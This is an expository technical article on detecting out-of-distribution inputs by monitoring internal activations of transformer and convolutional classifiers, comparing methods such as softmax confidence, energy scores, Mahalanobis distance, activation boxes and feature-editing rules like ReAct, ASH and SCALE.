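# Monitoring the internal layers of transformer classifiers to detect anomalous inputs

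## What is an activation monitor, and what does it read inside a transformer?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, for example photographs into a thousand kinds of object or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Many image and text classifiers are transformers, neural networks that cut an input into pieces and pass the pieces through a stack of near-identical layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. An activation monitor computes an anomaly score from some of these activations and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. A flag means the input looks unlike the classifier's training data, and someone should check it before acting on the predicted class.

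Monitors are needed because a classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. A network with ten outputs for ten digits has no output for "not a digit", and its confidence is a poor warning that something is wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%. They attributed such high confidence to the softmax function, which exponentiates raw class scores to turn them into probabilities, so that a modest lead in raw score becomes near-certainty. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at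 least 0.95. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) still reports a long tail of overconfident predictions when standard models are given images clearly unlike their training data.

A deployed system cannot check its answers against the true labels, because nobody supplies them at run time. Cheng and colleagues list four indirect checks: comparing the answer with another sensor, applying outside knowledge such as the laws of motion, testing whether successive predictions agree, and inspecting the network's own decision mechanism. Activation monitoring does the last of these and needs only the network and a sample of normal data, not a second sensor or a sequence of inputs.

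### One image through ViT-B/16

The standard image transformer is the Vision Transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, also of length 768, called a token. The network places one more token, the class token, in front of the 196 patch tokens, with the same starting value for every image. It then adds a learned vector to each of the 197 tokens to mark its position.

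The tokens now pass through 12 blocks. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for all 197 vectors entering block $\ell$, the block computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

LN is layer normalization. It subtracts the mean of each token's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only step in which tokens exchange information. Each token receives a weighted mix of vectors computed from all 197 tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens. Twelve attention heads do this in parallel. MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. It widens the vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function called GELU, and narrows the result back to 768.

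Two details of the block matter for monitoring. The first is GELU, which multiplies a number $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Large positive values pass almost unchanged and large negative ones shrink to almost nothing, but small negative values stay slightly negative, whereas the older ReLU function sets every negative value to zero. The second is the residual connection, the "+" in each equation, through which a block adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. After block 6, the class token holds its starting vector plus twelve additions, two from each block, so the activations of neighbouring blocks overlap heavily.

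After block 12, the network normalizes the class token once more. The resulting 768 numbers are the penultimate features, $\phi(x)$. A linear head multiplies them by a matrix and adds a constant vector, $z(x) = W\phi(x) + b$. For the ImageNet collection of photographs, this gives 1,000 logits, one raw score per class. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. There is no ReLU between the last block and the head, so penultimate features in a ViT can be positive or negative. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that this violates the assumption of non-negative features behind some monitors designed for convolutional networks, the older image models that slide small filters across a picture.

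A text classifier can have almost the same structure. The base version of the language model in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 12 blocks of width 768 and a class token at the front. The other tokens are words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 30,000, with a separator token after each sentence and an added vector that marks which of two sentences a token belongs to. The number of tokens varies with text length. BERT normalizes after each addition, whereas ViT normalizes before each step. To build a classifier, developers attach a label layer to the final vector of the class token and retrain the whole network on labelled examples. This retraining also matters for monitoring, since Devlin and colleagues warn that without it the vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence.

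A monitor can read any of these places, and they differ in size and in their connection to the label.

| Place | Numbers per image in ViT-B/16 | Relation to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Class token after a block | 768 per block | Leads to the label through the later blocks |
| Mean over tokens after a block | 768 per block | Summarizes the whole image, patch tokens included |
| Feed-forward output | 768 per token per block, before the addition | The block's latest contribution, without the running sum |
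| Penultimate features | 768 | Direct input to the linear head |
| Logits | 1,000 | Raw class scores |

The head uses only the class token, so the 196 patch vectors have no effect on the answer after block 12. A monitor that averages over tokens there reads mostly numbers that the classifier discards, which may be a weakness or a reason to monitor them. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) observes that most published methods use the penultimate features or logits, at the bottom of the table. Keeping every activation is rarely practical because one block alone produces 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers per image, far too many to describe statistically from an ordinary training set without compression.

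### From activations to an alarm

A monitor follows the same procedure whichever activations it reads. Its builder runs training data through the finished classifier, stores the chosen activations, and fits a description of what is normal among them. At run time, the monitor measures how far a new input's activations differ from that description and compares the result with a threshold. The literature calls these methods post hoc because they leave the classifier's weights unchanged.

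The simplest monitor watches a single activation. Cheng and colleagues describe one that computes the activation's mean and standard deviation over normal data, then raises an alarm when a new value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the values follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of normal inputs pass. But activations are correlated, so checking each one separately can miss anomalies. Suppose two activations are always high or low at the same time. An input that makes one high and the other low is strange, even though each value is ordinary on its own. Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from a mean relative to how the training data vary in each direction, catches such combinations, and many monitors build on it.

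Setting the threshold requires only normal data, and a common choice is to accept 95% of normal inputs. These inputs should be separate from those used to fit the monitor, because the monitor fits its own data too closely and the true false alarm rate would be higher than planned. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) keeps the two samples separate for this reason. Some monitors also have settings that need tuning, often on example anomalies. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) allows this but draws the tuning anomalies from classes that do not appear in the test, because tuning on the test anomalies themselves, as several earlier papers did, inflates the results.

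### Kinds of anomaly

Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). Under semantic shift, inputs belong to new classes, such as an image of a dog given to a classifier trained only on cats and mice. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the style or quality of the inputs changes, for example when the classifier receives a blurred photograph or a painting of a cat.

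Whether a monitor should flag the blurred cat depends on what the monitor is for. If the classifier still labels the image correctly, an alarm is a nuisance. Zhang and colleagues therefore run a second, "full-spectrum" test in which corrupted and restyled images of known classes count as normal, and find it a significant challenge for all the current approaches they tried. In other experiments the same images count as anomalies, so a monitor sensitive to blur does well there but badly on the full-spectrum test.

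OOD inputs also differ in how close they are to the training classes. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes of animals, plants, vehicles and household things. Photographs of house numbers are far OOD for this classifier. Images from CIFAR-10, which has ten other classes of animals and vehicles, are near OOD and harder to tell apart from the training data. The researchers reached an AUROC (a ranking score, explained below) of about 96% when they did this harder task themselves. With ImageNet's thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far OOD by meaning, so they used how well existing detectors performed. Near OOD is therefore harder than far OOD on their ImageNet benchmark by construction.

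Adversarial inputs differ from blurred images or new classes of object because someone designs them to deceive the classifier. In the classical case, an attacker makes a change to an image that a person can't see but that causes the classifier to mislabel it. The altered image may still show a familiar object. An attacker who knows about the monitor can also search for a change that deceives both the classifier and the monitor. Detecting OOD inputs well is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will detect adversarial ones.

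### AUROC, FPR95 and the false-alarm problem

Two figures dominate the results. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly receives a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen normal input. With $S^+$ for the score of the anomaly and $S^-$ for that of the normal input, and ties counting half, *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) writes it as

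$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the monitor tends to rank normal inputs as more anomalous than the anomalies. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but FPR95 does. FPR95 is the share of anomalies that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of normal inputs pass, so lower is better.

The meaning of FPR95 depends on which group counts as "positive". The definition just given treats normal inputs as positive, as did the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022). Version 1.5 and *What Information Matters?* (2026) treat anomalies as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that the monitor flags when its threshold catches 95% of anomalies. AUROC is the same under both conventions, so it is safer to compare across papers.

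Neither figure reflects how rare anomalies are. Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are anomalous, and its monitor has an FPR95 of 30% in the first sense. The monitor misses 30 anomalies and catches 70. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 normal inputs, producing 4,995 false alarms. Only 70 of the 5,065 alarms, about 1.4%, are correct, so a reviewer has to check about 72 flagged inputs for each real anomaly. Even a monitor with an FPR95 of zero, which would catch all 100 anomalies, would be correct in only about 2% of its alarms at this threshold. Under the other convention, a monitor with an FPR95 of 30% would catch 95 anomalies and raise 29,970 false alarms.

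A stricter threshold that accepts 99.9% of normal inputs would reduce the false alarms to about 100. You can't tell from AUROC or FPR95 how many anomalies the monitor would still catch, because that depends on the extreme end of the two score distributions. When anomalies are rare, it is more informative to report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, at a stated anomaly rate.

*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) calculates how often an anomaly detector for surveillance video would raise false alarms. The detector compared each frame's features, from four off-the-shelf networks including two vision transformers, with the nearest features of normal footage. When trained and tested on the same dataset, it had an average AUROC of 0.704. At a threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames, with ten frames a second, the median false-alarm rate was 26,406 an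 hour, or about seven a second. An AUROC of 0.704 is only fair, and better monitors would raise fewer false alarms, but AUROC alone doesn't show whether the false-alarm rate is low enough for use. When the normal footage came from a different dataset, the average AUROC fell to 0.499, which is no better than chance, so the description of normality did not carry over to a new source.

### The baselines that need no internal layers

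Reading internal layers takes extra work, so it is worthwhile only if it detects anomalies better than the output alone does. The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's confidence in its chosen class. MSP does surprisingly well given how often classifiers are confidently wrong. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiment, the digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on noise, yet MSP separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90% because confidence on real digits was usually even higher. MSP can therefore be useful for detection even when its absolute values are misleading, as long as they differ between normal and anomalous inputs.

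The other baseline is the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. In its simplest form, with logits $z_c$,

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

Higher energy counts as more anomalous. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities. For example, if three classes have logits 10, 0 and 0, adding 10 to each leaves the probability of the first class at about 0.9999 but moves the energy from about −10 to about −20. Liu and colleagues show a similar difference with two real images. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave a photograph of a house number a confidence of 0.99 and an image from its own test data 1.0, which are too close to be useful, but the energy was −7.11 for the house number and −11.19 for the test image.

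Across six OOD datasets, the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six datasets. On ImageNet, with the convolutional network ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues found energy better on far OOD (AUROC 89.5% against 85.2%) but no better on near OOD, where both scored about 76%. Results also vary with architecture. In Guglielmo and Masana's 2026 experiments, the energy score averaged 84.0% with ResNet-50 and 72.4% with ViT-B/16, so beating only the energy score may be weak evidence that a monitor for a ViT works well.

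The features may contain useful information that MSP misses. Shin and Kim (2026) note in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that MSP is a single number computed from 768 features, so at any given point it responds to small changes in only one direction and not in the other 767. The same is true of any smooth one-number score, including an activation monitor's, so this does not by itself make MSP worse than its rivals. But a score sensitive to other directions could add information, and sometimes one does. With a ViT-B/16 trained to classify CIFAR-100, Fort and colleagues detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 91.9% using MSP and 95.5% using Mahalanobis distance on the penultimate features. The advantage depends on the task, however. Shin and Kim report that feature-based monitors designed for OOD inputs are consistently worse than MSP at finding a classifier's mistakes on its own classes.

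Borji constructed an attack that leaves no warning in the classifier's output. It reverses the classical adversarial attack by changing an image until people can no longer recognize it, while keeping the classifier's original, correct label at a confidence of about 1.0. In experiments on convolutional and other non-transformer networks, MSP and the energy score flagged none of these images. A Mahalanobis monitor on the features flagged all of them, but an attack adapted to the monitor evaded it too, without becoming less successful against the classifier.

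## How do the monitors built for convolutional networks work?

The main kinds of activation monitor were first developed on convolutional networks, whose structure shaped their design. Each filter of a convolutional layer, also called a channel, produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, which records how strongly the filter responds at each position in the image. A ReLU usually follows and sets negative values to zero. Near the end, many networks use average pooling, which averages each map over its positions and leaves one number per channel. In ResNet-50 this gives 2,048 non-negative penultimate features. Much of the literature calls a unit that produces one activation a neuron.

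| Monitor | Layers first monitored | Data needed | Convolutional feature it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off patterns | Last hidden layer | Labelled training data | Zeros from ReLU |
| Boxes | Up to four hidden layers near the output | Labelled training data | None in particular |
| Mahalanobis detector | End of every block | Labelled training data and outlier examples | Spatial maps that average to one number per channel |
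| Deep k-nearest neighbours | Every layer | Labelled training data, kept at run time, and a calibration set | Spatial maps of fixed size |
| ReAct | Penultimate features | Training data, plus noise images for tuning | Non-negative pooled channels |
| ASH and SCALE | Penultimate features | No training data, but a percentage to tune | Non-negative pooled channels |

### On-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced each neuron's value to one bit, which is 1 if the value is above zero and 0 if ReLU has cut it to zero. To build the monitor, they ran the training images through the trained classifier, kept those it labelled correctly, and stored the last hidden layer's bit patterns in a separate set for each class. At run time, the monitor checks whether the new input's pattern is in the set for the predicted class and raises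 an alarm if it isn't. For example, if the classifier labels a scooter as a car with high confidence, the scooter's pattern may still match none of those that cars produced in training.

Exact matching would be too strict because a layer of 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, while MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has only 60,000 training images. The monitor therefore also accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most $\gamma$ bits. With $\gamma = 1$, a stored pattern of 001 also admits 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons and $\gamma = 2$, each stored pattern admits 820 others. A binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions, stores these large sets and lets the monitor check a pattern in time proportional to the number of neurons. In practice, such diagrams can handle only about 200 neurons, so for wider layers the researchers proposed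 monitoring only the neurons with the most influence on the class score.

Their MNIST experiment tested whether the monitor caught the classifier's mistakes, which made up 1.19% of the validation images. With $\gamma = 0$, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and 10.7% of those were misclassified. With $\gamma = 2$, it flagged only 0.6%, and 31.7% of those were misclassified. A flagged image was about three times as likely to be misclassified at the higher setting, but these figures imply that the share of all mistakes caught fell from about 69% to 16%.

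An alarm from this monitor guarantees that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern within $\gamma$ bits of the new input's pattern. The prediction may still be right, and an input that raises no alarm may still be anomalous.

A threshold of zero makes sense because ReLU separates active from inactive neurons there. Without ReLU, the builder has to choose another threshold for each neuron, such as its average value on the training data. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a later version that uses percentiles as thresholds. This version also handles convolutional layers by pooling each feature map to one number before turning it into a bit. It replaces the decision diagram with arrays that a graphics processor can search in parallel.

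### Boxes

A single bit per neuron does not record how large the activation is. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead records each neuron's range of values. For each class, the method collects the activations of correctly classified training images and groups them with k-means, which puts nearby points in the same cluster. It then stores the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each cluster. These limits define a box with one dimension per neuron. A class whose images form several clusters gets several small boxes, which enclose less empty space than one large box would.

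At run time, the monitor accepts an input if its activations lie inside any box of the predicted class. A box stores only two numbers per neuron, however large the training set, and it works with any activation function. The researchers also tried to build the pattern monitor for a layer of 84 neurons, but the 8-gigabyte laptop they used ran out of memory.

To test the boxes, Henzinger and colleagues trained classifiers on some of a dataset's classes and treated the rest as new. On MNIST, they compared all combinations of the last three hidden layers, accepting an input only if every monitored layer accepted it. The last layer alone was precise enough when the classifier had been trained on most of the digits, but when it had been trained on only a few, combining layers worked better than using any single layer. This may be because a classifier trained to separate two or three digits can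 discard most other information by its last layer, while earlier layers retain it.

Boxes become harder to use as layers get wider, because a single neuron outside its range is enough to trigger a false alarm. Suppose each neuron independently leaves its range on 0.1% of normal inputs. A layer of 40 neurons would then flag about 4% of normal inputs, and a layer of 768 neurons about 54%. Real activations are correlated, so the increase would be smaller, but wide layers still call for caution. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a variant that raises an alarm only when more than a set number of neurons leave their ranges.

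Small changes in the input can also cause false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes this problem on a laboratory race track, where slight changes in daylight could push activations beyond what the monitor had stored. Cheng's method, which works for both boxes and patterns, computes how far every activation could move if each training image changed by a small amount. The monitor then accepts everything within those limits. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of normal inputs, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before.

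### Two neurons that vary together

A box checks each neuron separately, so it can miss the odd combinations that Mahalanobis distance catches. Take two neurons with mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, whose values in training ranged from −2 to 2. (These are values before ReLU, so they can be negative.) The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) both lie inside the box, and both are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from the mean in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are very different:

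$$d^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}, \qquad d^2(1,1) = \frac{0.2}{0.19} \approx 1.05, \qquad d^2(1,-1) = \frac{3.8}{0.19} = 20.$$

The 1.8 is twice the correlation, and 0.19 is one minus its square. If the two values together follow a bell curve, about 59% of normal inputs have a larger distance than (1, 1), but only about one in 22,000 has a larger distance than (1, −1). A pattern monitor with a threshold of zero would also miss (1, −1), because about 7% of normal inputs have a positive first value and a negative second one.

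Henzinger and colleagues tried "octagons", which can exclude such points because they are boxes with additional limits on every pair of neurons, including on the difference between the two values. In the example, that difference is 2 at the point (1, −1), about 4.5 standard deviations from its mean. In their MNIST experiment, however, reading more layers helped more than describing one layer precisely. Plain boxes in four layers caught more new digits than octagons in one layer, gave fewer false warnings, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

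### The Mahalanobis detector

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) combines both improvements in a detector that accounts for correlations and uses the output of every block. The detector averages each feature map over its positions, so a block with 512 channels yields a vector $f_\ell(x)$ of 512 numbers regardless of the maps' size. This makes the statistics manageable but discards information about where in the image each filter responded.

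From the training data, the builder computes a mean vector $\mu_{\ell,c}$ for every class $c$ at every block $\ell$. The builder also computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ per block, which records how the features vary together around their class means. All classes share this matrix. For a new input, the detector takes the squared distance to the closest class:

$$D_\ell(x) = \min_c\; (f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c})^{\top}\, \Sigma_\ell^{-1}\, (f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}).$$

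The inverse matrix $\Sigma_\ell^{-1}$ gives the most weight to deviations in directions where training features vary least, so (1, −1) scores much higher than (1, 1) in the two-neuron example.

Lee and colleagues justify the shared matrix with a result from statistics. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax. They conclude that the features of a softmax classifier might follow such distributions. This is a reason to try the model but doesn't prove that it fits, because features with other distributions can also lead to a softmax. Sharing also provides more data for estimating the matrix, which has 131,328 distinct entries for 512 features. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in total but only 5,000 per class.

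The class means may matter less than this reasoning suggests. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tests a version of the detector that ignores the labels and fits a single distribution to all the training data. This version did almost as well as the original, which suggests that the detector's success does not depend on how the features separate the classes.

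The detector is improved by two further steps, the first of which is input pre-processing. It changes every pixel slightly to bring the input closer to the nearest class, then measures the distance again. This usually reduces the distance more for normal inputs than for OOD inputs, which widens the gap between them. The second step combines the blocks in a weighted sum, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell D_\ell(x)$. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, chooses the weights $\alpha_\ell$ that best separate sample normal inputs from sample anomalies. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images of each kind and drew the anomalies from the same dataset as the test anomalies.

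They measured the effect of each step on ResNet-34, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as anomalies:

| Score | AUROC | Anomalies caught when 95% of normal inputs pass |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.9% | 32.5% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 93.9% | 54.5% |
| Final features, with pre-processing | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| All blocks, without pre-processing | 98.4% | 91.5% |
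| All blocks, with pre-processing | 99.1% | 96.4% |

Either step alone brings most of the improvement. But both need tuning, and for the results in the table, this was done with real examples of the anomaly. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the tuning with adversarial images, which a builder can make from normal images. The AUROC fell from 99.1% to 95.5%. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 98.4% to 84.4%, not far above the softmax baseline's 79.5%.

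Layer weights that suit one kind of anomaly may not suit another. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on chest X-rays and measured the distance after every operation, including each convolution and ReLU. They added either a grey square or a white ring to the images and found that the two were easiest to detect at different depths. The best layer weights for detecting one made the other harder to detect.

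Detection was poor at the last hidden layer, where researchers commonly apply the Mahalanobis distance. When the anomalies were X-rays showing pacemakers, the AUROC was 57.1% there and 75.1% at the best point in the network. The second figure is an upper bound, because Anthony and Kamnitsas used the test anomalies to find that point. Detection was also generally better just after a ReLU than just before it. They propose using several detectors at different depths, each with its own threshold, to catch anomalies visible at only one depth. However, they used known anomalies to set the thresholds, and acknowledge that this would be difficult to do for every kind of anomaly.

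### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Boxes and class means both replace the training data with a summary. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) instead stores the activations of every layer for every training example. At run time, the method finds the $k$ training examples whose activation vectors form the smallest angles with the new input's at each layer, then checks whether their labels support the prediction. The experiments used $k = 75$. Early layers can have tens of thousands of activations, so an approximate search narrows the candidates first.

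For each possible class $j$, the method then counts the neighbours that carry a different label, over all layers:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\ell} \#\{\text{neighbours of } x \text{ at layer } \ell \text{ whose label is not } j\}.$$

In a network with four layers, this count runs from 0 to 300. To judge whether a count is unusually high, the method compares it with the counts for a calibration set, a few hundred labelled examples that the network did not train on. The support for class $j$ is the share of calibration examples whose count for their true label is at least as high as the new input's count for $j$. The method predicts the class with the most support, and that support is called the credibility. Suppose 30 of a new input's neighbours have labels other than the predicted class, and 15 of 750 calibration examples have counts of 30 or more. The credibility is then 15/750, or 2%.

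Monitoring every layer helps when an input's neighbours change between layers. An adversarial image of a panda may lie among pandas in the first layers and among school buses in the last. A monitor that uses only the last layer would detect nothing unusual, but the pandas in the earlier layers add to the count of neighbours that disagree with the label "school bus".

Papernot and McDaniel gave a digit classifier images of letters. The average credibility was 6%, whereas the average softmax confidence was 33%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 9% and 31%. These averages are encouraging, but they don't show how well the method separates anomalous inputs from normal ones, which can also have low credibility. If new normal inputs resemble the calibration set, no more than about 5% of them should have a credibility below 5%, which makes 5% a natural threshold. The average of 6%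 doesn't show how many of the letters would fall below it.

The method doesn't assume that activations follow a bell curve, but it needs the training activations at run time. It also compares whole feature maps position by position, so every input must produce the same number of activations. Fixed-size images meet this condition, but the builder has to pad or pool texts of varying length.

### Editing the features before scoring

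ReAct, ASH and SCALE change an input's penultimate features, pass them through the linear head, and compute a score from the output, usually the energy score. They don't measure distance from the training data. This makes them attractive when there are many classes. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reports an AUROC of only 55.5% for the distance-based Mahalanobis detector with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, against 86.2% for the energy score. The paper attributes the failure to the difficulty of fitting Gaussian distributions to a thousand classes.

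Those 2,048 pooled channels have similar average values on normal inputs, but on OOD inputs a few have very high values, which can raise the class scores and make the input look normal. ReAct therefore caps every feature at a constant $c$, replacing $h_i$ with $\min(h_i, c)$. Sun and colleagues set $c$ at the 90th percentile of activations on normal data (1.0 for this network), which they chose by comparing several percentiles on images of random noise. This lowered the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets from 58.4% to 31.4%. At the 65th percentile, the cap removed so much of the normal signal that FPR95 rose to 74.6%.

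Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did something that looks like the opposite. Their method, ASH, sets the smallest features to zero and keeps the large ones. It computes the cut-off separately for each image, for example at the 90th percentile of that image's own features, and so needs no statistics from the training data. The simplest version, ASH-P, only prunes. ASH-B also sets all the surviving features to one shared value, which preserves the original total. ASH-S multiplies the survivors by $e^{r}$, where

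$$r = \frac{\text{sum of all features}}{\text{sum of the features above the cut-off}}.$$

On the four datasets that Sun and colleagues had used, ASH-S reduced the average FPR95 to 22.8%. Like ReAct, it worked best on the penultimate features.

It was unclear why capping the large features and removing the small ones both help. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed pruning and scaling separately in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* and concluded that the benefit of ASH comes from the scaling. Their method, SCALE, computes the same $r$ as ASH but multiplies all the features by $e^{r}$ and prunes none.

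A small example shows the difference, using two feature vectors that each add up to 4. The even vector, (0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0), represents a typical normal input, and the peaked vector, (0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 3.0), represents a typical OOD input. ReAct caps features at 1, and the other methods place their cut-off so that two features lie above it. The sum of the edited features roughly approximates the class scores, so a good rule should leave the even vector with the larger sum.

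| Rule | Sum for the even vector | Sum for the peaked vector |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| ReAct | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| ASH-P (pruning only) | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| ASH-S (pruning and scaling) | 15.6 | 11.0 |
| SCALE (scaling only) | 32.8 | 12.5 |

The two largest features make up less than half of the even vector's total, so $r$ is 4/1.9, or about 2.1, and the multiplier is 8.2. In the peaked vector they make up most of the total, so $r$ is about 1.14 and the multiplier is only 3.1. ReAct and SCALE therefore use the same difference between inputs, but ReAct lowers scores when activation is concentrated in a few channels, while SCALE raises them when activation is spread out. Pruning alone has the opposite effect here, because it removes more from the even vector.

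Xu and colleagues derive this result by assuming that features follow bell curves with negative values set to zero, and that normal inputs have a higher mean relative to their spread. On average, a statistical test on ImageNet and five OOD datasets did not reject the bell curves, so assuming them is reasonable, though the test does not confirm them. Xu and colleagues also found that pruning alone steadily lowered AUROC, whereas Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning with ASH-P raised it from 86.2% to 89.0%. Xu and colleagues' main ImageNet tests use a different mix of OOD datasets, which may explain some of the disagreement.

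The advantage of scaling over pruning is clearer when both are tested on the same benchmark. With ResNet-50 on the ImageNet benchmark of *OpenOOD v1.5*, the energy score's near-OOD AUROC was about 76%. ReAct raised it to 77.4%, ASH-S to 79.6% and SCALE to 81.4%. On far OOD, ASH-S and SCALE tied at 96.5%. SCALE also leaves the predicted class unchanged, apart from a small effect of the constant that the head adds, because multiplying all of an input's features by the same positive number preserves the order of its class scores. ASH-S reduced the classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 75.5%.

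All three rules depend on features that are never negative. ReAct limits only high values, so a large negative feature passes through unchanged. For ASH-S and SCALE, non-negative features guarantee that $r$ is at least 1 and grows as the activation spreads more evenly. A ViT's features can be negative, so their total can be smaller than the sum of the largest features, or below zero. In that case, $r$ no longer measures how evenly the activation is spread.

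## What happens when these monitors are applied to transformers?

A monitor designed for convolutional networks can work on a transformer if the transformer's activations fit the monitor's assumptions. ASH and SCALE edit features and require them to be non-negative. On transformers, they often do worse than leaving the features unedited. Distance monitors don't depend on the sign of the features, and one of them, the Mahalanobis detector, does much better on some transformers than on ResNet-50.

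Guglielmo and Masana tested the editing rules on classifiers trained on ImageNet. They applied each rule to the penultimate-layer features, then computed the energy score and averaged the AUROC over five OOD datasets. Ranked Activation Shift, in the last row, is their own method for features that can be negative.

| Rule | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score without editing | 84.0% | 72.4% | 59.4% |
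| ReAct | 87.2% | 79.1% | 80.9% |
| ASH-P (pruning only) | 85.4% | 22.3% | 16.9% |
| ASH-S (pruning and scaling) | 89.7% | 22.7% | 26.9% |
| SCALE (scaling only) | 90.4% | 68.6% | 65.2% |
| Ranked Activation Shift | 86.6% | 81.5% | 84.9% |

Part of the drop from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 comes from the energy score, which is 12 points lower on the ViT before any editing. ReAct adds 7 points on the ViT and 3 on ResNet-50. SCALE adds 6 points on ResNet-50 but takes away 4 on the ViT, where ASH-S takes away 50. Guglielmo and Masana tuned the existing rules on held-out OOD examples and report the best settings, so poor tuning doesn't explain these losses.

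ASH-S reached only 22.7%, which means it usually ranks normal inputs as more anomalous than actual anomalies. Reversing its scores would give 77.3%, but the builder would need sample anomalies to discover the problem. Even the reversed result would be below the 81.0% that MSP reached on the same ViT without any editing. ReAct also does worse than MSP.

The failure extends beyond one ViT. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared eight ImageNet classifiers on eight OOD datasets, using the settings from the original papers. ASH-S scored 90.3% and 88.2% on two convolutional networks, but between 18% and 20% on four transformers, two ViTs and two Swin models. Swin models restrict attention to local windows and average their tokens at the end instead of using a class token. ReAct improved on the energy score on all four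 transformers.

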